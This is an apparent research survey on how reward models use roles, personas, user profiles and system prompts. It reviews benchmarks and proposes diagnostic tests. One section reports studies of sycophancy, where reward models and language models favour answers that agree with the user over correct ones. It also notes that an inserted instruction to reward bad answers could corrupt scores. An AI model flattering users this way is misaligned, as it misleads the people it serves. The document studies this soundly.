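The same answer tended to score higher when the prompt described a white or male person. But the size of the difference depended on which prompt had produced the answer, and this makes it possible to separate two effects. Let $c$ be a constant preference for the white prompt and $b$ a bonus that each response gets under its own prompt. Responses written under the white prompt gain both when that prompt returns, and responses written under the black prompt gain $c$ but lose $b$:

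$$c + b = 0.331, \qquad c - b = 0.153$$

Adding the equations gives $c \approx 0.24$, and subtracting them gives $b \approx 0.09$. For gender, the constant preference is also about 0.24 using their rounded figures, and the own-prompt bonus is about 0.15.

For one response from each prompt, the role-by-response contrast is the first response's change in score minus the second's. It averages $(c+b)-(c-b) = 2b$, twice the bonus, or about 0.18 for race and 0.29 for gender. The constant preference $c$ cancels because it is a prompt offset.

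GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes the constant preference but not the bonus, because responses to one prompt vary in how closely they fit the person described. If the reward model gives the bonus to those that fit best, they score above the group's average, and training makes the language model write more like them. The language model can then learn to answer the two prompts differently even though the request calls for the same answer.

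Word matching is a less likely explanation here than in most tests, because the responses contained none of the demographic words on the researchers' list. It is still possible, since the list's only words for race were "black" and "white", and a response that said "African American" could have stayed in the sample.

### Invariant, dependent and agnostic pairs

Demir and colleagues needed to decide which requests should get the same answer for both groups. Their dataset has 2,582 pairs of prompts, each with one of three labels:

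| Label | Number of pairs | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Both prompts should get the same advice, in the same tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | The demographic detail changes what a correct answer contains | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | A tailored answer and a neutral one are both reasonable | Advice before a blind date |

Invariant pairs serve the same purpose as the controls above, and dependent pairs resemble reversal pairs. The agnostic label covers cases where either ranking is defensible, such as the patient's daughter who is a nurse.

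One language model built the pairs and another labeled them, following a policy the researchers had developed with domain experts. To label a pair dependent, the model had to cite the specific content that should differ, and it treated positively framed requests as invariant by default. Demir and colleagues acknowledge that people can contest these judgments. They plan to release the prompt pairs but not the rubrics or the division of the data, to avoid presenting their labels as ground truth.

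They then trained a language model with this reward model to see what would happen to the gaps. The language model began with almost no difference between groups because they had first fine-tuned it on 10,000 prompts that mention no people. After 1,000 steps of ordinary GRPO on invariant pairs, they collected the responses written for each group. They also took the responses written for the other group and swapped the demographic words, for example changing "she" to "he". They scored both sets under the same prompt.

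The two sets had nearly identical scores before training. Afterwards, the responses written for the group in the prompt scored clearly higher, so the language model had learned to write differently for each group in ways that the reward model preferred. AI judges also rated the trained model worse at offering both groups the same substance and tone, assuming equal ability, and avoiding unsolicited comments about identity. Individual ratings were noisy (the judges' average kappa on invariant pairs was only 0.26), but the comparison averages over many responses.

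The best of the four remedies adds a penalty to training. For each prompt, the penalty is the squared difference between the average score of the responses written for that group and the average score of the other group's responses after the word swap. Both averages come from the same prompt, so the prompt's offset cancels. The remaining gaps were 0.41 to 0.97 points, smaller than under ordinary GRPO for all four groups, and scores on prompts without demographic content stayed about as high.

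The remedy was incomplete, because the gap between groups on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, still grew during training under every method. A difference also remained under a weaker remedy, which made the model's next-word probabilities similar for both prompts. When asked what a change management executive does, the model listed "Human resource expert" as the second duty for a man and "Gender Expertise & Inclusion Champion" for a woman.

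### A history that helps without being understood

A context can also raise a model's accuracy even though the model misses the part of the context that matters. This happened in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, where the contexts were lists of a user's earlier choices rather than stated roles. Each list had four pairs of responses, with one response in each pair labeled chosen and the other rejected. The users were simulated. In one dataset, one type of user always preferred the more helpful response and the other preferred the more honest one.

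The histories seemed to help a great deal. On that dataset, they raised training accuracy from 48 to 97 percent for a reward model with half a billion parameters, and from 50 to nearly 100 percent for one with a billion.

Yet when the researchers swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in the histories, the models changed only 14.05 percent of their predictions on average. This average covers only predictions that were right before the swap and that at least one swap should reverse. Where an item had several such swaps, the researchers took the share that changed the prediction, then weighted all items equally.

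They conclude that the models used the content of the histories but not the labels, perhaps by relying on which questions a user had asked before. But the smaller model had probably just memorized combinations of histories and answers. With histories, it got only 53 percent right on new prompts from the dataset where it had reached 97 percent in training, barely better than the 50 percent of a model without histories. Many of its correct predictions on new prompts would then have been lucky guesses, and there is no reason to expect those to reverse when the labels are reversed.

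Either way, the high training accuracy would have misled a developer who only compared results with and without the context. The same could happen with roles if the role text helps a model recognize training items. Reversing the relation but keeping the same words, as in "the oncologist's patient", is a stronger check than deleting the role.

Explicitly telling the models to pay attention to the labels didn't reliably help. The smaller model's flip rate rose from 6.8 to 9.0 percent on one dataset and fell from 20.8 to 8.2 percent on another.

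The proposed repair, preference-aligned test-time training (P-TTT), writes the choices into the network's weights. For each pair in the history, the network computes a vector $k^+$ at the last token of the chosen response and $k^-$ at the last token of the rejected one. It then updates one weight matrix in some of its layers:

$$W_{\text{new}} = W_{\text{old}} + \eta\, v\,(k^+ - k^-)^{\top}$$

Here $\eta$ sets the size of the update, and $v$ is a direction derived from the part of the network that outputs the score. For a new response with vector $k$, the update adds $\eta\, v$ multiplied by $(k^+ - k^-)\cdot k$. The dot product is positive if the new response resembles the chosen one more than the rejected one, and the score should then rise. Each user starts from the same original weights, and the network needs only one forward pass.

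Swapping the labels exchanges $k^+$ and $k^-$, so the adjustment changes sign. The researchers prove that in a network with a single such layer, the swap reverses the history's effect on the margin without changing its size. The preference reverses only if that effect is larger than the model's margin without any history. If that margin is 0.3 and the history adds 0.5, the total is 0.8, and swapping the labels makes it −0.2. If the margin without history is 0.7 and the history still adds 0.5, the swap lowers the total from 1.2 to 0.2, and the model still prefers the same response.

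P-TTT raised the average flip rate from 14.05 to 77.81 percent. Accuracy on new prompts improved less evenly. For the smaller model, it rose from 53 to 75 percent on the dataset with two types of user, from 60 to 64 percent with four types, and from 51 to 61 percent on a third dataset with many simulated users. So a model can respond strongly to the direction of the labels and still often choose wrongly.

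The method can't directly fix a reward model that fails to account for stated roles, because a statement like "The user is an oncologist" contains no chosen and rejected responses. A developer would first have to collect comparisons from oncologists.

### An identity in front of the answer

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, studied statements such as "I am a woman." They call these "query prefixes" in their abstract, but in the experiments they put them at the start of the response. The statements therefore describe whoever wrote the response, so the results don't show how a reward model treats the user's identity.

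Researchers trained reward models on public preference data, including Reddit questions where upvotes determine the better answer. These models see two answers together and judge whether the first is better. In one test, the two answers differed only in their prefix. A model trained on legal advice chose the copy with "I am a woman." over the plain copy 98.8 percent of the time, and over the copy with "I am a man." about 90 percent of the time.

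Such a high rate doesn't prove that the prefix matters much, because even a tiny bonus decides every comparison between otherwise identical answers. So the researchers also put prefixes on answers of different quality and measured how often the model still picked the better one. Its accuracy was about 79 percent without prefixes. Adding "I am a woman." to only the worse answer lowered accuracy by 18 points, and adding it to only the better answer raised it by 9. With the same prefix on both answers, accuracy hardly changed. The prefix outweighed real differences in quality in many cases.

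The comparison with the plain copy mixes the effect of the stated identity with the effect of having a prefix, because "I am a man." also scored higher than no prefix about 93 percent of the time. Perhaps this model favored answers that open with a personal statement, as answers on Reddit often do. A neutral prefix of the same length would have tested that. The comparison between the two identities is cleaner because both copies have a prefix.

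The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on the Reddit data generally favored "I am a woman." over both alternatives, while those trained on Anthropic's dataset of machine-written responses preferred no prefix. The underlying language models had different preferences before this training, but those preferences converged after training on the Reddit data. Kumar and colleagues take this as evidence that most of the bias comes from the preference data.

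Training on three copies of each example, with random prefixes and the human choice unchanged, can reduce the effect of irrelevant prefixes on accuracy. In one test, the effect fell substantially, even for prefixes from a category not used in training (race after training on gender, for instance), while ordinary accuracy stayed about the same. But this training teaches a model to always ignore the prefix, so it would be harmful when the prefix gives role information that should change the preference.

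### Agreeing with the user

Reward models can also give higher scores to responses that agree with the user. Researchers call excessive agreement sycophancy, and Perez and colleagues built an early test of it in 2022. As *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) describes the format, the user gives some personal background and core beliefs, then asks which of two positions the language model supports. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that larger language models more often repeated the user's preferred answer. This result is about what language models write, not how reward models score responses.

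*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) connected sycophancy to reward models, which the paper calls preference models. In existing data on human preferences, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched the user's views. Both people and preference models sometimes chose a convincingly written sycophantic response over a correct one. Using preference models to train a language model or to select its responses sometimes made the output less truthful.

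A sycophantic reward model can pass a context-swap test because favoring agreement can reverse its preference when the role changes. Suppose a user asks whether the city should replace parking spaces with a bike lane, and the stated role is either a cyclist or a shopkeeper who relies on the parking. One response argues for the lane and the other against it. A reward model that always favors agreement would prefer the first response for the cyclist and the second for the shopkeeper. It would pass if the tester had marked those preferences as correct. Reversal pairs should therefore depend on what a person in the role needs or can do, not on what that person would like to hear.

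An invariant pair can check for this. In the biopsy example, the system prompt could state, "The user is the patient and believes that the biopsy was clear." P, which correctly reports cancer in two samples, should still score higher than the false answer "None of the samples contains cancer." The same should hold when the person with that belief is an oncologist.

A good response should sometimes agree with the user, as when a patient correctly says that two samples contain cancer. *From Preference Data to Personalization* describes a test called SycoDrift, which labels each user claim for its validity, its stakes and how open the question is, so that a grader can tell appropriate agreement from agreement with a claim that needs correcting. Testers can make the same distinction by including both true and false beliefs among their controls.

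### Why a test needs reversal pairs and invariant pairs

A test might have 100 reversal pairs and 100 invariant pairs, where the invariant pairs mention the other role without giving it to the user. A reward model that ignores the role text never gets both roles right on a reversal pair, but it passes every invariant pair. A model that reacts to the word "oncologist" wherever it appears could pass every reversal pair and fail every invariant one. Either half of the test alone would give one of these models a perfect score, and averaging the halves would give both models 50 percent.

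The strict scoring used for contrast sets could also apply to each reversal pair and its controls, but it can make a fairly good model look poor if each pair has many controls. With six controls and an independent 95 percent chance of passing each one, a model would pass all six only 74 percent of the time. The tester should also report results for each type of control, which shows whether failures come from, for example, negation or length.

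Both kinds of pair are also needed to test a model after an attempted fix. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) argues that language models defer to users as part of a more general tendency to revise their responses when the prompt contains new information. In its experiments, when the user and an apparently reliable source disagreed, models agreed more often with the source. If the same mechanism supports both deference to users and ordinary use of context, reducing sycophancy could make a model less responsive to roles it should consider.

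Demir and colleagues saw a possible case of this when they trained on a mixture of pairs and applied their penalty only to the invariant ones. On multiple-choice questions that call for equal treatment, the model with their best remedy kept its early accuracy, while the model trained with ordinary GRPO lost some. But on questions that call for different treatment, the model with the remedy was less accurate than the GRPO model. AI judges found no similar drop in the quality of its longer answers to dependent requests, so the problem may be limited to the multiple-choice format. A test with only invariant pairs would have shown the improvement but not the possible drop in accuracy on dependent ones.

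## What published tests have found

Reward models seem to use context best when it names the quality that the better response should have. They do worse when they must infer that quality from a description of a person. This pattern comes from several studies with different designs, some of which tested models that are now more than two years old. Hardly any of the contexts were actual roles.

### Criteria, scenarios and system prompts

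The clearest evidence comes from Pitis and colleagues, who in 2024 tested eight existing models on their Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR) items, where two contexts favor different responses. They also used Multifaceted Bench, a dataset that gives each user request several system prompts, each with its own response. They paired responses to the same request and checked whether a model preferred the one that belonged to the system prompt it was given.

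| Model | RPR, criterion stated | RPR, scenario only | Multifaceted Bench, system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 87.6% | 77.3% | 65.5% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 86.7% | 74.9% | 67.9% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 79.9% | 67.5% | 64.4% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 92.5% | 81.1% | 68.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 90.1% | 74.8% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 85.0% | 74.5% | 61.6% |
| Llama 3 (70B) | 72.6% | 66.9% | 56.4% |
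| Llama 3 (8B) | 67.9% | 63.4% | 56.6% |

UltraRM and Mistral RM are reward models with no special training in using context. Prometheus-2 is a judge trained to compare responses against a stated criterion. The other five are language models that the researchers prompted to rate each response.

Accuracy without context was close to 50 percent almost everywhere, so every model in the table was using the context to some extent. But UltraRM's accuracy fell by 10 points when a scenario replaced the criterion, and GPT-4 Turbo's fell by 15. The human judges' agreement with the labels fell by only 2 points, so unclear scenarios can't explain much of the drop. The models were worse at working out what a person in that situation would want.

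The figures would also be lower under stricter scoring that counted a pair only when the model was right under both scenarios. If UltraRM did equally well under both scenarios in each pair, its 77.3 percent would mean that it was right under both for between 55 and 77 percent of pairs. By the same calculation, 65.5 percent on Multifaceted Bench could mean being right under both for as few as 31 percent of pairs.

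The Multifaceted Bench results are harder to interpret. Pitis and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have been lower because the benchmark wasn't designed for comparisons of this kind. For example, two system prompts might both suit the same response, which would make the expected winner arbitrary. However, a model that the researchers fine-tuned on RPR reached 79 percent, so the untuned models' 56 to 69 percent was well short of what was possible.

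Instruction training mattered more than size. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 Instruct beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 without instruction training on all three tests. Some of this difference may come from general skill at rating, because the models without instruction training were also worse at ordinary comparisons with no added context.

Prometheus-2 did worse on RPR than the two ordinary reward models, even though it had been trained to judge by stated criteria. Its training data may be the reason. It was trained on the same kind of comparisons as those in Preference Bench, where one response is usually better whatever the criterion, so it could have learned to judge well without relying much on the criterion. On Multifaceted Bench, it scored 57.3 percent without a system prompt, and adding the prompt raised its score by only 7 points, compared with 15 for UltraRM.

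### Instructions to prefer bad answers

Pitis and colleagues also tried two extreme instructions. In one, they told the model that the user was collecting bad examples and that it should "give poor responses higher ratings." A model that followed this instruction would reverse its usual preferences. They added this instruction to 1,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where people had chosen between two chatbots' answers, and to the comparisons in Preference Bench. The percentages below show how often each model still preferred the response labeled better in the dataset.

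| Model | Chatbot Arena, no instruction | Chatbot Arena, told to prefer bad answers | Preference Bench, no instruction | Preference Bench, told to prefer bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraRM (13B) | 77.1% | 71.9% | 88.8% | 46.7% |
| Mistral RM (7B) | 77.6% | 64.8% | 89.4% | 50.5% |
| Prometheus-2 (7B) | 70.6% | 61.8% | 95.0% | 71.1% |
| Llama 3 Instruct (8B) | 72.7% | 69.8% | 88.3% | 86.5% |
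| Llama 3 Instruct (70B) | 77.8% | 35.2% | 91.6% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 72.0% | 39.3% | 85.4% | 30.9% |

Only Llama 3 Instruct (70B) and GPT-4 Turbo mostly followed the instruction on both datasets. Results for the two Llama 3 models without instruction training (not shown) barely changed. Pitis and colleagues conclude that models sometimes ignore added context completely.

The accuracy of Llama 3 Instruct (8B) fell by only 2 or 3 points, as one would expect if it were ignoring the instruction. But UltraRM's accuracy fell by 42 points on Preference Bench, so at least 42 percent of its preferences changed, and it can't have been ignoring the instruction there. On Chatbot Arena, the same instruction lowered its accuracy by only 5 points.

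The other explanation is that the instruction did affect the models' scores, but their trained preference for good answers outweighed it. For example, the instruction could cut a good answer's lead from 4 points to 1 without changing the model's choice. Average score margins would reveal this, but the published results include only accuracy.

The RPR results suggest that Llama 3 Instruct (8B) doesn't neglect context in general. It preferred the right response 85 percent of the time when the context was a sentence stating a reasonable criterion and both responses were good. Its failure here must therefore have something to do with the request for bad examples. Perhaps its preference for quality was too strong, or it didn't treat the request as a change in the standard it should apply.

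The second instruction described a game of nonsense in which the response should make no sense and the rating should be random, so the ideal result was 50 percent. GPT-4 Turbo came very close on both datasets (49.8 and 49.3 percent), while UltraRM scored 71.8 percent on Chatbot Arena and 59.7 percent on Preference Bench. But a model that responds to the demand for nonsense by preferring the more nonsensical response is not rating at random. Such a preference might be why Llama 3 Instruct (70B) scored 28.9 percent on Preference Bench. An ordinary reward model also can't give random ratings, because it always computes the same score from the same text.

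We can infer little about roles from these results. A role rarely makes a bad answer the right one, and both responses in a well-made reversal pair are good, so the model's preference for quality is much less of an obstacle. Some developers would also want a reward model to ignore an instruction to reward bad answers, because otherwise anyone who could insert one into a prompt could corrupt the scores.

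### Demographic personas

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) tested whether describing a person's demographic group moves a reward model toward that group's opinions. Elle ran seven open reward models, including UltraRM, between March and November 2024. The models scored the listed answers to 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of American opinion.

A persona came before the question in one of three forms. The first was a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female." The second was an instruction to answer as a member of a particular group, and the third was a survey question about the person and their answer to it. The personas covered twelve traits, including age, income, religion and political party.

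Elle converted each model's scores for the possible answers to a question into shares that add up to one:

$$p(\omega \mid q) = \frac{e^{r(q,\omega)}}{\sum_{c} e^{r(q,c)}}$$

Here $r(q,\omega)$ is the score of answer $\omega$ to question $q$, and the sum runs over all the answers. A prompt offset cancels in these shares, so the persona can affect them only by changing the answers' scores relative to each other.

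The next step was to compare these shares with the answers that members of the group had actually given. For a question with $N$ ordered answers, alignment is

$$1 - \frac{W}{N-1},$$

where $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale by which one would have to move the model's shares to match the group's. Perfect agreement gives 1. Elle averaged this over all the questions, with and without the persona.

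Most models matched a group's opinions better without the persona than with it. Elle reports almost no statistically significant effects of steering, but the study's own significance tests don't quite support that wording. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares paired measurements without assuming a bell curve, found a difference between persona and no persona for all three forms (p < 0.001). The effect sizes were 0.086, 0.148 and 0.064; researchers commonly call 0.1 small and 0.3 medium. Personas therefore changed alignment by small but detectable amounts.

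Even that doesn't establish that the models were insensitive to personas in practice. Elle didn't set a tolerance in advance, and the alignment measure can hide large changes in preference if a model's scores are close together. Suppose 70 percent of a group choose "likely" over "unlikely". Without the persona, the model scores "unlikely" 0.1 points higher, and with it, the model scores "likely" 0.1 points higher. The preference has reversed to match the group's majority, but alignment rises only from 0.775 to 0.825. If the leads were 3 points, the same reversal would raise alignment from 0.35 to 0.75. The shares cancel offsets in the scores, but they still depend on how widely each model spreads its scores.

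There may also have been little room to improve. People within a demographic group disagree about most survey questions, and different groups' answers overlap, so even a model that captured each group's opinions perfectly would need to shift its scores only slightly for many groups.

A second experiment used StereoSet, a dataset in which one continuation of a sentence repeats a stereotype and another contradicts it. Elle reports that personas made two of the five models tested more likely to reward the stereotype and one less likely, and had little effect on the other two.

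Both studies tested UltraRM. It followed a stated criterion 87.6 percent of the time on RPR, but it was also among the models for which Elle found no dependable benefit from personas. A survey answer such as "A very good thing" is unlike the chatbot replies that reward models learn from, and "I was born as a female" is a much less clear guide to which answer should win than a criterion is. A model that seems insensitive in one of these tests can therefore seem quite responsive in another.

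### Requests written to suit one response

RMGAP uses four requests that each suit a different response. It is the best recent test for separating the use of context from general quality, because its design determines what a model would score if it ignored the context. Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations of reward models and judges.

To measure stability, they also checked how often a model gave exactly the same ranking under all three wordings of a request.

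| Model and method | Two-way accuracy | Best of four | Same ranking for all three wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the request (theoretical) | 50% | 25% | 100% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, reward model | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3-235B, ranking all four at once | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, ranking all four at once | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, rating each from 1 to 10 | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |
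| DeepSeek-V3.2, rating each from 1 to 10 | 52.5% | 29.2% | 42.3% |

The Skywork model, with 8 billion parameters, did about as well as language models many times its size and was far more stable. Its two-way accuracy of 70.0 percent is clear evidence that it uses the request. Any two responses in an item, with the two requests written for them, form a reversal pair, so the model was right under both requests for between 40 and 70 percent of those pairs.

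A model that ignored the request would be perfectly stable, so stability alone doesn't show that a model is good. Two of the configurations come fairly close to such a model. They are language models trained by direct preference optimization, and they score a response by how much more probable that training made it. They gave the same ranking for all three wordings 56 and 59 percent of the time, about as often as the Skywork model, but their two-way accuracy was only 54 and 55 percent.

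The poor results for ratings from 1 to 10 are probably due to ties. Two responses often get the same whole number, and Zhou and Li count a tie as an error. That would explain why a small Llama model that rated responses this way scored 30 percent, well below chance.

Some of RMGAP's requests change the audience, such as the one for teenagers at a safety workshop, so of these studies it comes closest to an audience test. However, Zhou and Li report results by subject area (chat, writing, reasoning and safety) and give no separate figure for requests that change the audience. The requests also differ in content, so a model could get part of its 70 percent without taking account of what teenagers need.

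### Long profiles of one user

A profile can include much irrelevant information along with everything needed to choose the right response. In the test by Ghate and colleagues, where full profiles greatly lowered accuracy, each profile contained about 200 statements about the user's values and four about style. The six models tested included GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Skywork reward models. When a user's values favored one response and their preferred style favored the other, the models tended to favor the one that matched the style. This suggests that a role that calls for different content may be harder for a reward model to use than one that calls for a different tone.

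Profiles also make it hard to know what a model would score by ignoring them. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo choose between RPR responses on behalf of five invented users, then tested whether other models made the same choices when given the user's profile. UltraRM matched 74.6 percent of the choices on average, and 84.7 percent for the second user. But because the second user had common tastes, a model they had fine-tuned matched 78 percent of that user's choices without seeing any profile. It matched only 31 percent of the third user's. UltraRM's 73.6 percent for the third user is therefore probably better evidence that it used the profile than its higher score for the second.

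The same problem affects the best-known figure from a more recent benchmark, *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the models in that comparison no information about the user, because ordinary reward models aren't trained to handle a user profile. The best existing model reached only 75.94 percent accuracy, and the paper concludes that reward models struggle with personalization. But that figure is a no-context baseline, so it can't show how well a model uses context.

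The 2,830 test items come from real questions about the arts, lifestyle and society. Each question has a list of points that the person who asked it wanted an answer to cover. Gemini 3 Flash, a Google model, wrote one response that covered those points and one that deliberately avoided them. If the responses differed only in how well they suited that person, a model that wasn't shown the person's profile should have scored about 50 percent. Most of the 17 general-purpose models scored between 60 and 75 percent.

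Ma and colleagues attribute this to an overlap between what one person wants and what nearly everyone wants. In one item, a person wanted advice on communicating with a supervisor. The chosen response recommends a constructive conversation, while the rejected one concentrates on technical matters, so a model could pick the first based on what most people would prefer.

The human ratings also suggest that the chosen and rejected responses differ in more than personal fit. Ma and colleagues describe them as otherwise equally good, but raters gave the chosen ones between 4.89 and 4.97 out of 5 for helpfulness, depending on the subject, and the rejected ones between 4.30 and 4.55. Style may also help to distinguish them. A simple classifier that saw only how often each response used common words such as articles and prepositions could tell chosen from rejected responses 61 to 65 percent of the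 time. This is well above chance, though Ma and colleagues take it as reassurance that style is an unreliable guide.

The more relevant experiment added the profile, made up of ten of the person's earlier questions and the explanations they had written with them. Accuracy fell, which shows that the models reacted to the profile text, though apparently not in a useful way. Accuracy returned to the baseline, and often rose above it, when a separate model first turned the history into a list of points the person would probably want. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98 to 99 percent when given the true list, but this test is generous because the same model had written the responses from that list.

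As in the earlier results with criteria and scenarios, models choose well when told what to look for, and much less well when they have to infer it from facts about a person. But nobody scored the same two responses with a different person's profile, because the dataset has only one person for each question. Without that swap, we can't tell whether the added history failed to help because the models couldn't interpret it or because a long block of unfamiliar text disrupted their scores.

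Ma and colleagues also checked whether a reward model's accuracy on their benchmark predicts its usefulness in practice. They ranked six reward models by accuracy and compared that with a ranking by how well the responses each model selected from 16 candidates covered the points users wanted. The rank correlation was 0.26, rising to 0.37 when they used the models for reinforcement learning instead. Both correlations were higher than those for two earlier benchmarks, but with only six models, neither can be distinguished from zero. The least accurate model ranked second in both uses.

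### A role that never changes

RoleRMBench, a role-play benchmark by Ding and colleagues, never swaps the role within an item, so it tests only indirectly whether reward models take account of roles. The best open reward model, InternLM2-20B, scored 70.6 percent, GPT-4o scored 69.1 percent, and GPT-5 scored 67.6 percent. Several reward models that do well on general benchmarks scored close to 50 percent.

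Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B scored 70.1 percent on RoleRMBench and 70.0 percent on RMGAP. On RMGAP, 20 of those points must come from using the request. But RoleRMBench has no published no-role baseline, so the model's score there might not depend on the character description at all.

Low scores are also ambiguous, because most of the benchmark's seven categories concern skills such as moving a story forward, handling a change of scene or keeping the user engaged. A reward model could reliably favour replies that sound like Harry Potter and still score low because its rankings differ from the annotators' on pacing.

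The category closest to the question is role consistency, which measures whether a response fits the character. InternLM2-20B scored 67.6 percent, and the best open reward model in that category scored 70.4 percent. But the published percentages imply that the category has only 71 items, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points either way. Swapping the character while keeping both replies the same would be more informative.

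### Professional roles and relationships

Few published tests, if any, change the stated profession or relationship while keeping the two responses fixed. The closest evidence comes from scenarios that mention what someone is doing, requests that sometimes name an audience, and demographic descriptions. There seems to be no evidence on relationships, such as the user supervising the AI or learning from it.

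There is also little evidence about recent models. *Personalized RewardBench* includes Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, but its main results for them leave out the context. The newest models with published results on swapped contexts are those in RMGAP, such as DeepSeek-V3.2, and none of them is from the latest generation.

A bare statement of role, such as "The user is an oncologist", gives a reward model less information than an RPR scenario, which usually hints at the desired answer. The models of 2024 would therefore probably score lower on such statements than the 63 to 81 percent they scored on scenarios. It is not yet known whether newer models have closed that gap, but a fairly small test could answer the question.

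| Context | Study | Models | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion for judging a response | Pitis and colleagues | Eight untuned models, 2024 or earlier | Accuracy on RPR (about 50% without context) | 68 to 93% |
| Scenario about the person asking | Pitis and colleagues | The same eight | Accuracy on RPR (about 50% without context) | 63 to 81% |
| System prompt | Pitis and colleagues | The same eight | Accuracy on Multifaceted Bench (50 to 57% without context) | 56 to 69% |
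| Instruction to prefer bad answers | Pitis and colleagues | The same eight | Share of preferences for the better answer (lower is better) | Below 40% on both datasets for only two models |
| Demographic persona | Elle | Seven open reward models, run in 2024 | Change in alignment with the group's survey answers | Effect sizes of 0.06 to 0.15, with no reliable improvement |
| Request written to suit one response, sometimes naming an audience | Zhou and Li | 24 configurations, including DeepSeek-V3.2 | Two-way accuracy and best of four (50% and 25% if the model ignores the request) | At best 70.0% and 49.3% |
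| Full profile of values and style | Ghate and colleagues | Six models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash | Accuracy with the profile (42% without it for the best reward model) | Below 75% |
| User's earlier questions | Ma and colleagues | 17 general-purpose models, including GPT-5.1 | Accuracy without the profile | Up to 75.9%; adding the raw profile lowered accuracy |
| Fixed character in a role-play | Ding and colleagues | Existing reward models and judges, including GPT-5 | Accuracy with one role per item (no-role baseline unknown) | 70.6% for the best open reward model |

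## Finding the cause of a failure and testing a repair

Several faults could lead a reward model to rank the plain-language biopsy answer (P) above the clinical one (T) for both readers. Its scores may hardly depend on the prompt. It may use the request but not the role, or respond to the role too weakly to overcome a general preference for P. The item counts as a failure in every case, but the repair depends on the fault.

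### Where the role gets lost

Four checks can separate these faults, once the tester has confirmed that the role text reaches the model.

The tester should first check whether the reward model uses the prompt at all, by keeping P and T but changing the request from "What does this prostate biopsy show?" to "Write the diagnosis line for the pathology database." T should now score higher than P, whoever is asking. If the margin barely moves, the responses alone determine the ranking, and the problem isn't specific to roles. If T gains several points, the model uses the request, and the tester can move on to the role.

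The next check is whether the network represents the role internally. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the network's internal states. Here the probe would distinguish patient prompts from oncologist prompts using only the state at the last token, where the model computes its score. It should be trained on some items and wordings and tested on others. Accuracy near 50 percent suggests that information about the role never reaches the last token, at least in a form that a simple classifier can read. High accuracy can be misleading if the probe merely detects the word "oncologist", so the test should include prompts like "The user is the oncologist's patient."

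A successful probe doesn't show that the role affects the ranking. In many reward models, the score is a weighted sum of the numbers in the last token's state $h$:

$$r(x,y) = w \cdot h(x,y) + b$$

The role-by-response contrast is then $w \cdot D$, where

$$D = \big[h(x_{\text{pat}},P) - h(x_{\text{pat}},T)\big] - \big[h(x_{\text{onc}},P) - h(x_{\text{onc}},T)\big].$$

If the oncologist role adds the same vector to the states for P and T, that vector cancels, so $D$ is zero and the ranking stays the same even though the probe can identify the role perfectly. $D$ can also be large but at right angles to $w$, so the final layer gives it no weight. To tell these two cases apart, the tester can freeze the rest of the network, train a new final layer on reversal pairs and try it on unseen items. If the new layer succeeds, the network already had the necessary information and only the final layer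 needed changing.

The last check applies when the contrast is positive but the preference doesn't reverse. Let $s$ be the average of P's margins under the two roles, and $\Delta$ the contrast. Then

$$m_{\text{pat}} = s + \tfrac{\Delta}{2}, \qquad m_{\text{onc}} = s - \tfrac{\Delta}{2}.$$

The model is right under both roles only if $\Delta/2$ is larger than the size of $s$. If P leads by 2.7 for the patient and 1.3 for the oncologist, then $s$ is 2.0 and $\Delta/2$ is 0.7, so the role's effect would have to be almost three times as large for the model to be right under both roles. The tester can sort the items by the size of $s$. If preferences reverse between roles when $s$ is small but not when it is large, a general preference is outweighing the effect of the role.

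| Result | Likely fault | Repair to try first |
|---|---|---|
| The margin barely moves even when the request changes | The responses alone determine the ranking | Training pairs whose winner depends on the prompt |
| The request moves the margin, but a probe can't recover the role | The role doesn't reach the last token | Attention training, or a separate pathway for the system prompt |
| The probe succeeds, the contrast is near zero, and a new final layer works | The final layer gives the relevant information no weight | A new final layer |
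| The probe succeeds, the contrast is near zero, and a new final layer fails | The network hasn't learned which responses suit the role | Fine-tuning the whole network on reversal pairs |
| The contrast is positive, but only evenly matched responses reverse | General preferences outweigh the role | Reversal pairs in which one response has a large lead without the role |

### Deleting or replacing the context

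Dou, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran a version of the first check in *Lost in the Context*. They trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of dialogues with preferred and rejected replies. They then deleted increasing amounts of the context (the earlier conversation and the current request), starting from the beginning. Accuracy was 72.0 percent with the full context, 71.9 percent with half of it deleted and 68.5 percent with 90 percent deleted. It fell to 61.8 percent only when 97 percent was deleted.

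This matters for roles because a system prompt comes at the start of the context and would be deleted first. But the deletions spared the end, where the latest request usually is, and Dou and colleagues found that most of the text relevant to judging a reply was also near the end. A person might therefore have lost only a few points too. The model could do nearly as well on this dataset without the start of the context, but the result doesn't show what it would do with a role that changed the right answer.

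They also edited individual contexts so that a good response no longer suited them. In one case, the response's score rose from 2.87 to 2.95 after the edit. The two scores belong to different prompts, so their offsets may differ, and the rise alone doesn't show that the reward model failed. Scoring a second response under both prompts would have shown whether it did.

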